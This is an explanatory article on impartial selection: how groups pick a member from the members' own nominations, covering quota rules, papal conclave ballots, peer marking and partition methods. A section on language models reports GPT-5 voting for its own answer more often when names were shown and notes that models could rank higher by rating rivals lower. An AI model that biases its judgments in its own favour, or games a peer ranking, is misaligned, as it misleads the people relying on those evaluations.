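# Impartial selection: choosing a group's most popular member when the voters are also the candidates

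## Choosing a member by the members' own votes

Impartial selection is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into joint decisions. A group must choose one or a few of its own members using only the members' nominations. Olckers and Walsh (2022) point out in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* that most of social choice theory keeps voters and candidates separate. In impartial selection they are the same people, so a member may vote to improve her own chances of winning. A selection rule is impartial if a member's vote never affects whether she herself wins. Researchers study how well such a rule can still find the member with the most support.

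Groups often choose a member by the members' own votes. *Sum of Us*, by Alon, Fischer and colleagues, lists the American Mathematical Society and the Game Theory Society among the bodies whose members elect officers from among themselves. Professional footballers also vote one another player of the year. Letting an outsider decide often doesn't help because, as Moulin observes in *Impartial Peer Evaluation*, only the experts in a community of experts know enough to judge one another's work.

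### A vote among six

Six colleagues are awarding a prize to one of the group. Each writes down one name other than their own. Whoever gets the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the person whose name comes first alphabetically.

| Member | Names | Votes received | Votes received if Ana names Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | Cleo | 3 | 2 |
| Cleo | Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | Ana | 0 | 1 |
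| Eve | Ben | 0 | 0 |
| Finn | Ben | 0 | 0 |

Ben wins with three votes to Ana's two. One of his votes came from Ana, who thinks he deserves the prize more than any of the others. If she had voted for Dan instead, Ben and Ana would have tied at two votes each, and Ana would have won the prize because ties are broken alphabetically.

Nobody voted for herself in either case, and Ana's own total stayed the same. But she can change the total of the person just ahead of her. Dan is a convenient person to vote for instead, since he had no votes before and is no threat with one. As a result, the group gets a different winner, and Ana's vote misrepresents what she thinks.

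Holzman and Moulin (2013) show in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* that no way of breaking ties makes the most-votes rule impartial. If a coin toss replaced alphabetical order, for example, Ana's switch would lift her chance of winning from zero to one half. Similar situations arise in real votes. Robert Lewandowski, who won FIFA's 2021 men's award, had voted for the runner-up, Lionel Messi, but Messi had not voted for him. Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022) describe this case in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* and add that one can only speculate about the motives.

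### Graphs, rules and impartiality

A nomination graph shows the votes as a point for each member and an arrow from each voter to each member she nominates. A member's score, or indegree, is the number of arrows that point at her. Δ is the highest score in the group, so Δ = 3 in the original vote.

Researchers use two versions of the ballot. In the single-nomination model, every member names exactly one other member, as the six colleagues do, so the scores in a group of *n* members add up to *n*. In the many-nominations model, a member may name any number of others, or nobody. The two models are also called plurality and approval, respectively, in some papers. In the many-nominations model, Ana could draw level with Ben by handing in a blank slip, without having to name Dan.

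A selection rule, or mechanism, turns any nomination graph into a result. A deterministic rule always picks the same winner from the same graph. A randomised rule may draw lots, so it gives each member $i$ a probability $f_i$ of winning. A deterministic rule is the special case in which every $f_i$ is 0 or 1. In some papers, a rule may leave the prize unawarded, and in others it chooses a set of $k$ winners. A rule that must always fill all $k$ places performs exact selection.

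Now let $x_i$ be member $i$'s ballot and $x_{-i}$ the ballots of everybody else. A rule is impartial if

$$f_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = f_i(x_i', x_{-i})$$

for every member $i$, every pair of ballots $x_i$ and $x_i'$ she might cast, and every combination of ballots from the others. One counterexample is enough to fail the test, and the six-member vote supplies it. With the other five ballots fixed, Ana's chance is 0 if she names Ben and 1 if she names Dan.

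The condition still lets a member's vote affect which other member wins. Mechanism design theorists usually dislike rules that let one person change another's outcome without changing her own, and they call such rules "bossy". Holzman and Moulin want members to have this power, because a member's opinion would be wasted if her vote could not change anyone's outcome.

Impartiality alone is also easy to achieve. The rule "Finn always wins" is impartial, but it ignores every ballot. "Whoever Ana names wins" is impartial too, because Ana can never win and the other five members have no say. The difficulty is choosing impartially while still taking everyone's votes seriously.

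### What the members are assumed to want

The theory depends on an assumption about members' motives. Holzman and Moulin suppose that each member's only selfish interest is in whether she gets the prize, and that she also has a disinterested opinion about who should get it if she does not. Ana, for example, would like to win. If she cannot, she has no stake in whether Ben or Eve wins, though she has a view on which of them deserves to. Alon and colleagues represent the selfish interest as a utility of 1 if a member wins and 0 otherwise. They note that their results still hold if members care who else wins, provided each puts her own selection first. People with friends or rivals in the group may not fit the assumption.

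It does so by making impartiality the same thing as strategyproofness, the standard demand that nobody can ever gain by misreporting her opinion. Suppose Ana honestly favours Ben. A strategyproof rule must then give her at least as good a chance when she names Ben as when she names Dan:

$$f_{Ana}(\text{Ben}, x_{-Ana}) \ge f_{Ana}(\text{Dan}, x_{-Ana}).$$

But Ana might instead have honestly favoured Dan, while the other five cast the same ballots. Strategyproofness then requires the reverse inequality. Because the rule depends only on the ballots, not on the opinions behind them, it must satisfy both inequalities, so Ana's chance of being selected must be the same whichever ballot she casts. The same argument applies to every member and every pair of ballots, so a strategyproof rule must be impartial. Conversely, an impartial rule is strategyproof, because a member whose ballot cannot change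 her chance cannot gain by altering it. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, state that this equivalence holds if a member's utility depends only on her chance of being selected.

The argument also applies to members who don't want to be selected. Suppose the six are choosing someone to take the minutes for a year, and Ben, who has three votes, doesn't want the job. He can switch his own vote from Cleo to Ana, who then also has three votes and wins the alphabetical tie-break. For a member who wants to avoid selection, both inequalities flip, and together they still give an equality. An impartial rule therefore stops both reluctant and ambitious members from using their votes to affect their own selection, and nobody needs to know in advance which members are which.

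Athenians had reason to use Ben's trick in the fifth century BC, when they voted in *ostracisms* to expel a fellow citizen from the city for a time. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) point out in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* that a citizen who feared expulsion had reason to vote for somebody else likely to attract many votes, whether or not that person deserved to go. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) see the same incentive in proposals to have AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned and should be destroyed.

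The equivalence guarantees only that a member has no reason to lie. Under an impartial rule, every possible ballot serves her selfish interest equally well, so she also has no selfish reason to take care to vote honestly. The theory relies on her disinterested opinion to motivate an honest vote.

### How far short of the favourite

An impartial rule cannot always choose the member with the highest score, so researchers usually measure how far short it falls with a ratio. A rule is α-optimal, for a number α between 0 and 1, if the expected score of the member it selects is at least α times Δ on every graph.

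Take a lottery that gives Ben and Ana even chances in the original six-member vote. The winner's expected score is 2.5, which is five sixths of Δ. That figure describes one graph, however, and α is a promise about all of them. Drawing the winner's name from a hat shows the difference. The draw is plainly impartial. Six votes spread over six members make an average score of 1, so on the original vote the hat achieves one third of Δ. If all five of the others had named Ben, Δ would be 5 and the average would still be 1. For six members with one vote each, then, the hat is only 1/5-optimal. For *n* members it is 1/(*n* − 1)-optimal, a guarantee that fades to nothing as the group grows. (Alon and colleagues turn the fraction upside down, so that a ratio of 5 in their paper is 1/5-optimality here.)

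In *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019) proposed measuring the shortfall in votes instead. An additive guarantee limits how far the winner's expected score can fall below Δ on any graph. The hat falls two votes short on the original six-member vote and at most four short on any vote of that size, so its additive guarantee for six members is 4.

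The two measures can rate the same result very differently. If one member has a single vote, nobody else has any, and a deterministic rule picks one of the others, the ratio is zero, the worst possible, but the shortfall is only one vote. If the favourite in a large group has 100 votes and the winner has 50, the ratio is a respectable one half, but the shortfall is 50 votes. Caragiannis and colleagues were motivated by cases like the first, where tiny scores reduce the worst-case ratio of every deterministic impartial rule to zero, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish sensible rules from silly ones. A small additive guarantee is also attractive because a deterministic rule that never falls more than one vote short must choose the favourite whenever she leads by two or more.

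### From a dollar to a prize

The idea of impartiality began in work on dividing money. In *Impartial division of a dollar*, de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) asked how partners should divide something like a year's profit when each has an opinion about what the others contributed. Under their approach, a partner cannot overtly favor herself, because she makes no statement about her own share. Nor can she gain covertly by shading her report on the others, because that report has no effect on what she receives. They also require consensus, meaning that if some division agrees with every report, the rule must adopt it.

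With three partners, only one rule meets these demands. Suppose the partners are Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ben reports that Ana and Cleo deserve equal shares, and Cleo reports the same of Ana and Ben. The only report from Ana that would agree with both is that Ben and Cleo deserve equal shares, and if she made it, everyone would get a third. Her report cannot affect her own share, so she gets a third whatever she reports. The same reasoning determines the other two shares.

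Suppose Ana reports that Ben deserves twice as much as Cleo. Ben's share, calculated from Ana's and Cleo's reports, is then two fifths, and Cleo's, calculated from Ana's and Ben's, is a quarter. The three shares add up to 59/60, so the last sixtieth of the profit goes to nobody. This rule leaves some money undistributed whenever the three reports conflict.

Four or more partners can avoid the waste. De Clippel and colleagues divide the profit into equal parts, one per partner, and make each partner the residual claimant of a different part. She receives whatever is left of that part after the others take their shares, which don't depend on her report. This doesn't work with three partners, because only the residual claimant could compare the other two, and her report is set aside.

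Holzman and Moulin describe their problem as the indivisible counterpart of dividing a dollar, since a prize cannot be split. Randomised rules make the two problems similar again, because a lottery divides one unit of probability among the members much as the earlier rules divided money. The ballots contain far less information, though, since each member gives only a name instead of the full set of proportions that each partner gave.

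Two lines of work on the prize began independently around 2010, with different requirements for a rule. Holzman and Moulin took the axiomatic approach, listing properties that a reasonable rule ought to have and asking which of them an impartial rule can satisfy together. Positive unanimity requires that a member named by everyone else win, and negative unanimity requires that a member named by nobody not win. Other axioms require that an extra vote never turn a winner into a loser, or that every member's ballot matter in at least some situation. The axiomatic approach does not treat any single rule as the ideal to imitate.

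Alon and colleagues start from an ideal, choosing the members with the highest total score, and ask how closely an impartial rule can approach it. Computer scientists normally approximate because exact answers take too long to compute. Counting votes is easy, but Alon and colleagues approximate so that the set of acceptable rules includes some that are strategyproof.

Both papers prove that requiring impartiality limits how well a rule without chance can perform, but one measures the loss with axioms and the other with a ratio. If a rule gives the prize in the original six-member vote to Cleo, who has one vote, it breaks neither unanimity axiom, because nobody has five votes and Cleo has some support. By the ratio the result is poor, because Cleo has only a third as many votes as Ben. Axioms can cover faults that no ratio measures, such as always ignoring Finn's ballot. But a single unusual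 vote is enough for a rule to fail an axiom, however well it behaves in all the others. The ratio measures degrees of failure, but it treats the vote count as the whole of a candidate's merit.

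## Why forbidding self-votes is not enough

Groups that elect one of their own often forbid members to vote for themselves. The six colleagues had that rule, but Ana could still take the prize from Ben by naming Dan. The ban is more effective when a group also changes how it counts votes. For more than three centuries, the Catholic Church elected popes with a ban on self-votes and a fixed quota, which together make a single ballot impartial.

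### Standing, voting for oneself and holding back a rival

A member who wants the prize can put herself forward by saying so or by asking colleagues for support. She can also vote for herself, or vote for someone else to hold back a rival. People use "self-nomination" for both putting oneself forward and voting for oneself, but the two affect a count differently.

Standing as a candidate adds nothing to anyone's score. It may win over some colleagues, but they still decide how to vote. Members can campaign under a ban on self-votes, and also under impartiality, which concerns only ballots. If a group considers only members who stand, reluctant members can avoid being chosen by not standing. Ben can avoid a year of taking minutes this way, so he has no need to misuse his vote.

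If the six colleagues dropped the ban, Ana could gain more by voting dishonestly. She trails Ben by two votes to three when she honestly names him. If she named herself instead, she would gain a vote and he would lose one, so she would win by three to two. Under the ban, she can only draw level with him. The ban therefore halves the swing she can produce, from two votes to one. This makes manipulation succeed less often, but one vote is enough in a close race.

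### Leaving out self-marks

Many groups give marks instead of votes, and leave out the marks that members give themselves. Ng and Sun (2003), in *Exclusion of self evaluations in peer ratings*, found a flaw in this practice that has nothing to do with dishonesty. It can place one person above another even though everybody, including the person who comes out ahead, thinks the order should be the reverse. Three of the colleagues are enough to show how:

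| Marks given by | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 |
| Cleo | 7 | 6 |
| Average of all marks | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Average without self-marks | 6 | 7.5 |

All three rate Ana one mark above Ben, but Ana marks generously and Ben marks strictly. Without self-marks, different panels in effect judge the two, because Ben keeps Ana's generous mark and loses his own strict one, while the opposite happens to Ana.

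Ng and Sun prove that no ranking method that ignores self-marks can satisfy all three of these conditions: monotonicity (roughly, better marks never hurt a candidate), neutrality (candidates' names make no difference) and a weak form of unanimity. They discuss several remedies and find none ideal, though some may be acceptable in most cases.

Their objection is about fairness, but the same table also shows an incentive problem. Ben may sincerely be a strict marker, or he may have marked Ana down to beat her. If he had given her 9 and himself 8, Ana would have averaged 8 and finished first. The ban on self-marks doesn't distinguish between these motives, and Ben benefits either way.

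### How the Church policed self-votes

The cardinals of the Catholic Church elect a pope in a closed meeting called a conclave, nearly always from among themselves. The Third Lateran Council decided in 1179 that a pope needed the votes of two-thirds of the cardinals. Pope Gregory XV added detailed rules in 1621 and 1622. According to the Catholic reference site New Advent, he required a secret vote in which each cardinal named one candidate other than himself.

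Secrecy makes such a ban hard to enforce, because officials who don't know who cast a ballot can't tell whether he voted for himself. Gregory solved this problem with the design of the ballot paper. A cardinal wrote his own name at the top, his choice in the middle and an identifying phrase at the bottom, then folded and sealed the paper so that only his choice showed. If a candidate received exactly the minimum number of votes needed to win, officials checked the signatures to make sure he hadn't voted for himself. They had no need to check if he received more, because he would have had enough votes without his own.

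### Why a fixed quota is impartial

Gregory's rule is one of a family of quota rules, all of which are impartial on a single ballot. In the single-nomination model with *n* members, each rule sets a quota $q$ greater than $n/2$. A member wins if her score reaches $q$. If no member's score does, nobody wins.

At most one member can reach the quota, because two would need at least $2q$ votes between them, and $2q$ is more than *n*, the number of votes cast.

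Now consider member $i$, whose score is $s_i$. She wins exactly when

$$s_i \ge q.$$

Member $i$ must vote for somebody else, so her ballot adds nothing to her own vote count $s_i$, and she cannot change the quota $q$. If the others give her enough votes to reach the quota, she wins whomever she names, because no rival can reach it too. If they do not, she cannot win whomever she names. The same holds for every member, so no member's ballot affects whether she herself wins.

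Giving the prize to the member with the most votes fails this test because it compares a member's score with her rivals' scores, which she can change with her vote. A quota instead compares her score with a fixed number. With six voters, the smallest quota above half is four, so Ben's three votes would not have won him the prize, and Ana would have gained nothing by taking one of them away.

Both features of the quota are necessary. Suppose the colleagues lower it to three and settle ties alphabetically. Ben, Cleo and Dan name Ana, while Ana, Eve and Finn name Ben. Ana and Ben both reach the quota, and Ana wins the tie. But if Ben names Cleo instead of Ana, only he has three votes, so he wins.

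The quota also must not depend on how many people choose to vote. Suppose the colleagues may abstain, and the winner needs more than half of the votes cast. In the original vote, Ben has three out of six, which is not enough. If he abstains, he still has three votes, but only five are cast, so he wins.

### The extra vote

Gregory's signed ballots also allowed cardinals to change their votes. After an unsuccessful count, a cardinal could transfer his vote to someone else who had received at least one, and the identifying phrase let him prove which ballot was his. Pius X abolished these transfers in 1904, which left the signatures with only one purpose. Pius XII removed the signatures in 1945 with *Vacantis Apostolicae Sedis*, which had each cardinal write only the name of his choice, in disguised handwriting.

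Pius XII kept the ban on self-votes, but officials could no longer detect a breach. In the same document, he raised the majority required for election to two-thirds plus one. He said he did this to remove any doubt about whether the winner's own vote was among the two-thirds.

Later popes disagreed about the extra vote. John XXIII dropped it in 1962, and Paul VI required it again in 1975 (*The Election of the Roman Pontiff*, English text published by EWTN). John Paul II's *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996) returned to two-thirds, adding one vote only when the number of electors was not divisible by three. Its chapter on the election procedure does not ban voting for oneself. Benedict XVI's *Normas Nonnullas* (2013) required at least two-thirds of the electors present and voting.

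For a conclave of 120 cardinals, all of whom vote, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Votes needed | Self-votes | Fewest votes a winner can have from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory XV, 1621–22 | 80 | Banned, with a check on signatures | 80 |
| Pius XII, 1945 | 81 | Banned, with no means of checking | 80 |
| Benedict XVI, 2013 | 80 | No ban in the voting procedure | 79 |

The extra vote does what Pius XII wanted, because anyone with 81 votes has the support of at least 80 others, even if he secretly voted for himself. But it does not make the election impartial. A cardinal with exactly 80 votes from others loses if he obeys the ban and wins if he breaks it. Under the 2013 rule, the same is true at 79, so the extra vote only changes the number at which a self-vote decides the result. It also puts cardinals who obey the ban at a disadvantage, since they need 81 votes from others,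 when 80 would have been enough under Gregory's rule.

If members may vote for themselves and officials see only each person's vote total, the only impartial rules are those that ignore the votes altogether. So no other quota or way of processing the totals would do better.

To prove this, take any set of totals at which somebody wins, say Eve, and pick any vote. Because officials see only totals, the result cannot depend on who cast that vote, so suppose Eve did. If she now gives it to someone else, impartiality requires that she still win. Repeating this step can turn any set of totals into any other, so Eve must win however the group votes. The only other possibility is a rule under which nobody ever wins. An effective ban on self-votes blocks the argument because Eve cannot then have cast any of the votes she received, so changing her vote cannot change her own total.

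A group could enforce the ban without signatures. Each elector would receive an identical deck with one card naming each elector. He would publicly show and discard the card with his own name, then secretly put one of the others in the urn. The Church relies on conscience instead. Under the 1996 rules, which still apply on this point, each cardinal swears as he votes that he has chosen the person he thinks before God should be elected.

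### Ballots without a winner

A quota rule is impartial, but it often elects nobody. Six colleagues who each name one other person can vote in 5⁶ = 15,625 different ways. With a quota of four, only 630 of these, about 4 percent, produce a winner. Real voters do not choose at random, and they agree far more often than this. Even so, the six colleagues in the original vote would not have awarded the prize.

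If no candidate receives enough votes, the cardinals vote again. No candidate received the required 89 votes from the 133 electors on the first ballot of the May 2025 conclave, according to The Catholic Register's *Some popes were elected unanimously, but acclamation isn't an option now*. The rules allow up to four ballots a day, with pauses for prayer and discussion when the cardinals cannot agree.

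Holding repeated ballots weakens the protection. Suppose the quota is four, and Ana and three others all honestly favour Ben. If Ana votes for Ben, he wins and the contest is over. If she votes for Dan, there will be another ballot, in which she may do better. The proof still holds because her vote doesn't affect whether she wins the present ballot, but it does affect whether she gets another chance.

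After 33 or 34 unsuccessful ballots, depending on when voting began, the conclave moves to a run-off between the two people with the most votes on the last ballot. Under a Vatican (2007) decree, these two cannot vote in the run-off, a rule Benedict XVI kept in 2013. This separates the candidates from the voters completely.

The ballot that picks the finalists has no such protection. A cardinal in third place can reach the run-off by withholding his vote from the cardinal in second, just as Ana could overtake Ben. His rivals' totals matter because this ballot selects the top two, whereas they were irrelevant under the quota.

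The run-off may not end the deadlock, since a finalist still needs two-thirds of the votes. John Paul II had let the electors fall back on an absolute majority after long disagreement, which made a result much easier to reach. But a majority that knew this could refuse to compromise and wait until its own votes were enough. Requiring two-thirds removes that reason to wait, but risks a conclave that never finishes.

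Ponsatí and Zápal (2025) model voters who cast repeated ballots, possibly forever, until one candidate reaches a quota. They look for a candidate who is both "electable" (enough voters prefer him to endless disagreement) and "stable" (too few voters prefer any one alternative to him). With three candidates and voters who are somewhat willing to compromise, their condition for such a candidate to exist requires a two-thirds quota. This reason for the Church's threshold is unrelated to self-votes, since any fixed quota above half would be impartial on a single ballot.

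A committee that must award one prize in one meeting may not have time for repeated ballots. It can instead name a default winner in advance, who takes the prize if nobody reaches the quota. This works only if the committee ignores the default winner's own vote, because the default winner could otherwise keep a rival below the quota by not voting for them.

### How people vote when they stand to gain

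Experiments suggest that people vote strategically when it is clear what is at stake, though not as much as purely selfish voters would.

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*, asked participants to create pictures on a computer, submit them to exhibitions and review one another's work. In some sessions, but not others, the successful artists had to share a prize, so one person's acceptance reduced another's reward. Competition led to more varied pictures, but also to more unfair reviews and less agreement among reviewers.

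The researchers then collected 23,627 evaluations from people online who had nothing to gain. Competing reviewers had rejected more pictures, but the ones they accepted were no better on average because they had also rejected more of the good ones. A harsh review is not necessarily dishonest, but if competition had only made reviewers more demanding, the accepted pictures should have improved.

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) worked with larger sums and with people who knew one another. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* reports how they asked owners of very small businesses in India to rank their peers, then distributed cash grants at random to measure who could use the money best. The average return on the extra capital was 9.4 percent a month. For owners whose peers ranked them in the top third, the estimated return was 24 to 30 percent a month. The owners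 clearly knew things about one another that an outside lender would have struggled to find out.

Owners gave less informative reports when they believed that the rankings would influence who received grants, because they distorted their answers. Simple measures, including payments for accuracy, improved the incentive to tell the truth. The distortion is a problem for any group that picks winners by peer opinion, including funders who let grant applicants review one another, because the opinions become less reliable when they affect who wins.

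In *Evaluating Yourself and Your Peers*, Ma, Riener and Xu (2024) studied 2,386 economics students who worked in groups of five or six and then marked one another's contributions. For two years, participating students had to mark themselves as well as their groupmates. In the third year, the instructor banned self-marks.

Each student's project mark depended on the average mark she received from her group, divided by the group's highest average. A student who averaged 85 in a group whose highest average was 90 would receive about 94 percent of the marks at stake, so she could gain by lowering the leader's average. In Ma and colleagues' model, a student who cares only about her grade responds to the ban on self-marking by marking all her groupmates as low as possible, and the marks then carry no information about who did the work.

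Actual students did not act purely out of self-interest. When they could mark themselves, they gave themselves more than their groupmates gave them. But many marks clustered at the maximum, which looks more like a tacit agreement to be generous than like sabotage, and a good number of students did not take part. Ma and colleagues attribute these departures from self-interest partly to a reluctance to lie. Their comparison is less reliable evidence about the ban than a randomised trial would be, because the two conditions applied to different year groups and weaker male students abstained at different rates under each.

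### Language models that vote on one another

Developers have begun to let language models judge one another's answers, which makes the models both voters and candidates. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had four models answer difficult science questions and vote for the best answer, with self-votes allowed. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81.0 percent of the time when the answers carried anonymous labels and 88.4 percent when they carried the models' names. Ties rose from 14.1 to 23.2 percent of questions when names were shown, and every tie with names shown involved at least one model that had voted for itself.

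A high rate of self-voting does not prove self-interest. A model that has worked out an answer will often find the same reasoning convincing when it votes, and GPT-5 was right on 84.8 percent of these questions when working alone. The increase in self-voting after the names appeared is stronger evidence of self-interest, because a name does not show whether an answer is correct.

Leaving out self-ratings can make a group's ranking of its own members more accurate. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models rated their own and one another's answers from 1 to 10, and most rated their own answers higher than their peers did. On a test of truthfulness with known answers, peer ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for self-ratings.

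Margalit and colleagues note that dropping models' self-ratings does not guarantee impartial selection, because a model's ratings of its competitors still affect its relative rank. They did not design their models to exploit this, and their experiment measures bias rather than strategy. If developers trained models to climb such a ranking, the models could do so by rating their competitors lower.

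## Rules without chance: default winners and voting by district

For the single-nomination model, Holzman and Moulin build a series of rules around a default winner. The rules use no chance and always pick exactly one winner. Each rule fixes a fault in an earlier one, but the fix usually has a drawback.

### Plurality with default

Plurality with default stays close to giving the prize to whoever has the most votes. The group fixes a default winner, $d$, and ignores her vote. It then compares the members in pairs, leaving out the votes of the two people in each comparison. Write $s_i(-j,-d)$ for the number of votes member $i$ gets from people other than $j$ and $d$. A member $i$ other than the default wins if

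$$s_i(-j,-d) > s_j(-i,-d) \quad \text{for every other member } j.$$

If nobody meets this condition, $d$ wins.

Two members cannot both meet it, since each would have to beat the other in the same comparison. The rule is impartial because it excludes $i$'s vote from every comparison that involves $i$, and the default's vote from every comparison.

Suppose Finn is the default in the six colleagues' original vote. Ben had votes from Ana, Eve and Finn, Ana had votes from Cleo and Dan, and Cleo had one from Ben. Without Finn's vote, Ben and Ana have two each. Ben loses to Ana by two votes to one, because Ana's vote for him doesn't count when the rule compares them. But Ana only ties with Cleo, at one vote each, because Cleo's vote for her doesn't count either. Finn therefore wins with no votes. If Dan had been the default, Ben would have kept Finn's vote and won.

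If Ben names Finn instead of Cleo, Cleo loses her only vote, so Ana beats everybody else. Finn, who had the prize when nobody voted for him, now loses it even though he has gained a vote.

Holzman and Moulin call the rule "unpalatable" for three reasons, and name an axiom that rules out each. The default's vote never matters, which violates No Dummy, the requirement that every member's ballot change the winner in at least one situation. The default can win without any votes, which violates negative unanimity. An extra vote for the default can also make the default lose, which violates Monotonicity, the requirement that a winner still win if another member switches their vote to her.

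### Majority with default

The next rule restores Monotonicity by replacing the comparisons with a fixed quota. The group again ignores the default's vote, which leaves $n-1$ votes to count. Any other member wins if she has at least $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ of them ($n/2$ rounded up). Otherwise the default wins.

This quota is a strict majority of the counted votes, so the rule is impartial for the same reason as the quota rules for electing a pope.

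With Finn as the default, five of the six colleagues' votes count and the quota is three. Finn wins the original vote, and he still wins if Ben switches his vote from Cleo to Finn, because Ana has only two counted votes. In general, switching a vote to the default cannot give anyone else a majority.

The drawback is that this rule favors the default even more. Anyone who wins a majority of the counted votes would also have won under plurality with default, but a winner under plurality with default may not have a majority. If the six colleagues voted at random, Finn would win about 86 percent of the time and each of the others less than 3 percent. His own vote still doesn't affect the result, and he can still win without receiving any votes.

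The rule is less bad than this suggests if the shortfall is measured in votes. Caragiannis and colleagues note that the winner has at most $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ fewer votes than the most popular member. In a group of 100, the worst case is that a member with 50 votes, one of them from the default, loses to a default with none. A member with 51 votes always wins.

### Letting a member choose the default

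A default who wins without a single vote is hard to defend. Majority with default-maker avoids this by letting one member, the default-maker, choose the default with her vote, so the default always has at least one vote. The group ignores the default's own vote, and any third member with at least $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ of the remaining votes wins. Otherwise, the default wins.

Only the default-maker's vote decides who becomes the default, so nobody can use her own vote to gain that position. The default then has no vote, so she cannot vote to stop a rival from winning. The remaining members cannot change their own scores. The rule is therefore impartial, provided the default-maker can never win.

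The default-maker must be ineligible because otherwise their own ballot could decide whether they win. Suppose Finn is the default-maker and Ana, Ben and Cleo all name him. If he names Dan, he keeps all three votes and reaches the quota. If he names Ana, the group ignores her vote and he falls one short.

Barring the default-maker from winning violates No Exclusion, the requirement that every member can win on at least one set of ballots. It can also produce a poor winner. If Ben is the default-maker in the original vote, he can't win despite his three votes, and Cleo wins because he named her. The rule also requires the default-maker to name someone, and Holzman and Moulin note that it is the only one of their main rules that doesn't carry over to groups whose members may abstain.

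For an impartial and monotonic rule, No Exclusion is equivalent to positive unanimity, which requires that a member win if everyone else names her, although No Exclusion sounds much weaker. If Eve wins on some set of ballots, monotonicity ensures that she still wins as the other members switch their votes to her one at a time. Impartiality ensures that her own ballot makes no difference to whether she wins. She therefore wins whenever everyone else names her.

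In *Impartial decision making among peers*, Moulin (2010) describes an earlier rule meant to give everyone both a chance to win and a vote that matters. It divides the members into two groups. The first group holds a quota vote on its own members and, if that produces no winner, chooses a default in the second group, which then holds its own quota vote. Moulin objected that the groups have unequal influence, because the first can affect who wins in the second but not the reverse. At the time, he listed as an open question whether an impartial and monotonic rule could meet both aims using only single nominations.

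### Voting by district

The partition methods answer this question for groups of seven or more. Before the vote, the group divides its members into districts and chooses a default from the first district. That district needs at least four members, and the others need at least three. Unlike the random groups in some later rules, the districts are fixed, and their members vote on one another. Holzman and Moulin suggest a scientific prize with each field of research as a district.

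Each member names anyone in the whole group except herself. The count has two steps:

1. A member is a local winner if a majority of her own district names her. In the first district, the count leaves out the default's vote and requires a majority of the rest.
2. If there is one local winner, she takes the prize. If there are several, everyone who is not a local winner acts as a voter in a final between them, using the original ballots. A fixed order of districts settles ties. If there is no local winner, the default takes the prize.

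Suppose Gail and Hugo join the six colleagues, and the eight work in two offices of four. Dan, in the North office, is the default. A local winner in North needs two of the three counted votes there. A local winner in South needs three of the four votes, so all her office colleagues must vote for her. North wins ties.

| Member | Office | Names | First step: vote counts for | Final: vote counts for |
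|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | Eve | Nobody | Nobody |
| Ben | North | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Cleo | North | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Dan (default) | North | Ana | Nobody | Ana |
| Eve | South | Ben | Nobody | Nobody |
| Finn | South | Eve | Eve | Eve |
| Gail | South | Eve | Eve | Eve |
| Hugo | South | Eve | Eve | Eve |

Ana is the local winner in North with two votes, and Eve is the local winner in South with three. In the final, they have three votes each, and Ana wins the tie. On a simple count of all eight ballots, Eve would have won by four to three because of Ana's own vote.

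Under the partition method, Ana can name Eve at no risk to herself. Ben's and Cleo's votes made Ana a local winner, and no one else in North can also have a majority. Only votes from South decide whether Eve is a local winner. Ana's vote is not counted in the final, and the tie-break is fixed. If Dan wins by default instead, his vote cannot change that either, because it cannot create a local winner.

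To show that a rule is impartial, it is enough to check that no winner can make herself lose by changing her ballot. If a loser could win by changing her ballot, she would then be a winner who could lose by changing it back.

The method needs officials to know who cast each ballot so they can sort the votes by district and leave out the ones cast by finalists.

### What the districts achieve

Holzman and Moulin prove in Theorem 1 that every partition method is impartial and monotonic and satisfies Full Influence. Full Influence means that, for any two members, the first member's vote can decide whether the second wins. It implies No Dummy and No Exclusion. The default's vote now matters too. If Dan had named Eve in the example, she would have won the final by four to two.

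The tie-break must favour North for Full Influence to hold. A local winner in South always enters the final with three votes. Ana can have at most three, from Ben, Cleo and Dan, because everyone else who can vote in the final has named Eve. If South won ties, Ana could never beat a local winner from South.

For groups of seven or more, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | No Dummy | No Exclusion | Monotonicity | Negative unanimity |
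|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality with default | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority with default | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority with default-maker | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Partition methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Holzman and Moulin prove, with a theorem on the two unanimity axioms, that no impartial rule that always picks one winner can have "yes" in all four columns. According to Olckers and Walsh, someone can win without any votes because the group must always award a fixed number of prizes.

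Members can have unequal influence under a rule that satisfies Full Influence. A local winner needs two votes in North but three in South, and only Dan can win by default. Members also cannot affect every choice. Ana can help decide whether Finn beats a finalist from North, but she can never switch the prize from Finn to Hugo, because only members of South choose its local winner. Theorem 1 does not show that partition methods are the only rules with these properties. Tamura (2015), in *Characterizing minimal impartial rules for awarding prizes*, points out that Holzman and Moulin proposed the methods without characterising them.

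Holzman and Moulin's cross-partition methods let every member switch the prize between any two others in some situation. They need at least 13 members, in three or more districts with a separate default, and they divide each district in two different ways, such as by age and by gender. With three districts, a member is an "outer hero" if a whole age group in one of the other districts and a whole gender group in the other vote for her. She is an "inner hero" if everyone else in her own district votes for her. Outer heroes compete for the prize, or inner heroes if there are no outer heroes. Members of different districts can't both be outer heroes, because the divisions overlap and they would need some of the same votes. Holzman and Moulin consider these methods "too complex to qualify as practical award rules". They see the ordinary partition methods as natural and, apart from the default,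 similar to two-tier voting systems already in use.

### How often the default wins

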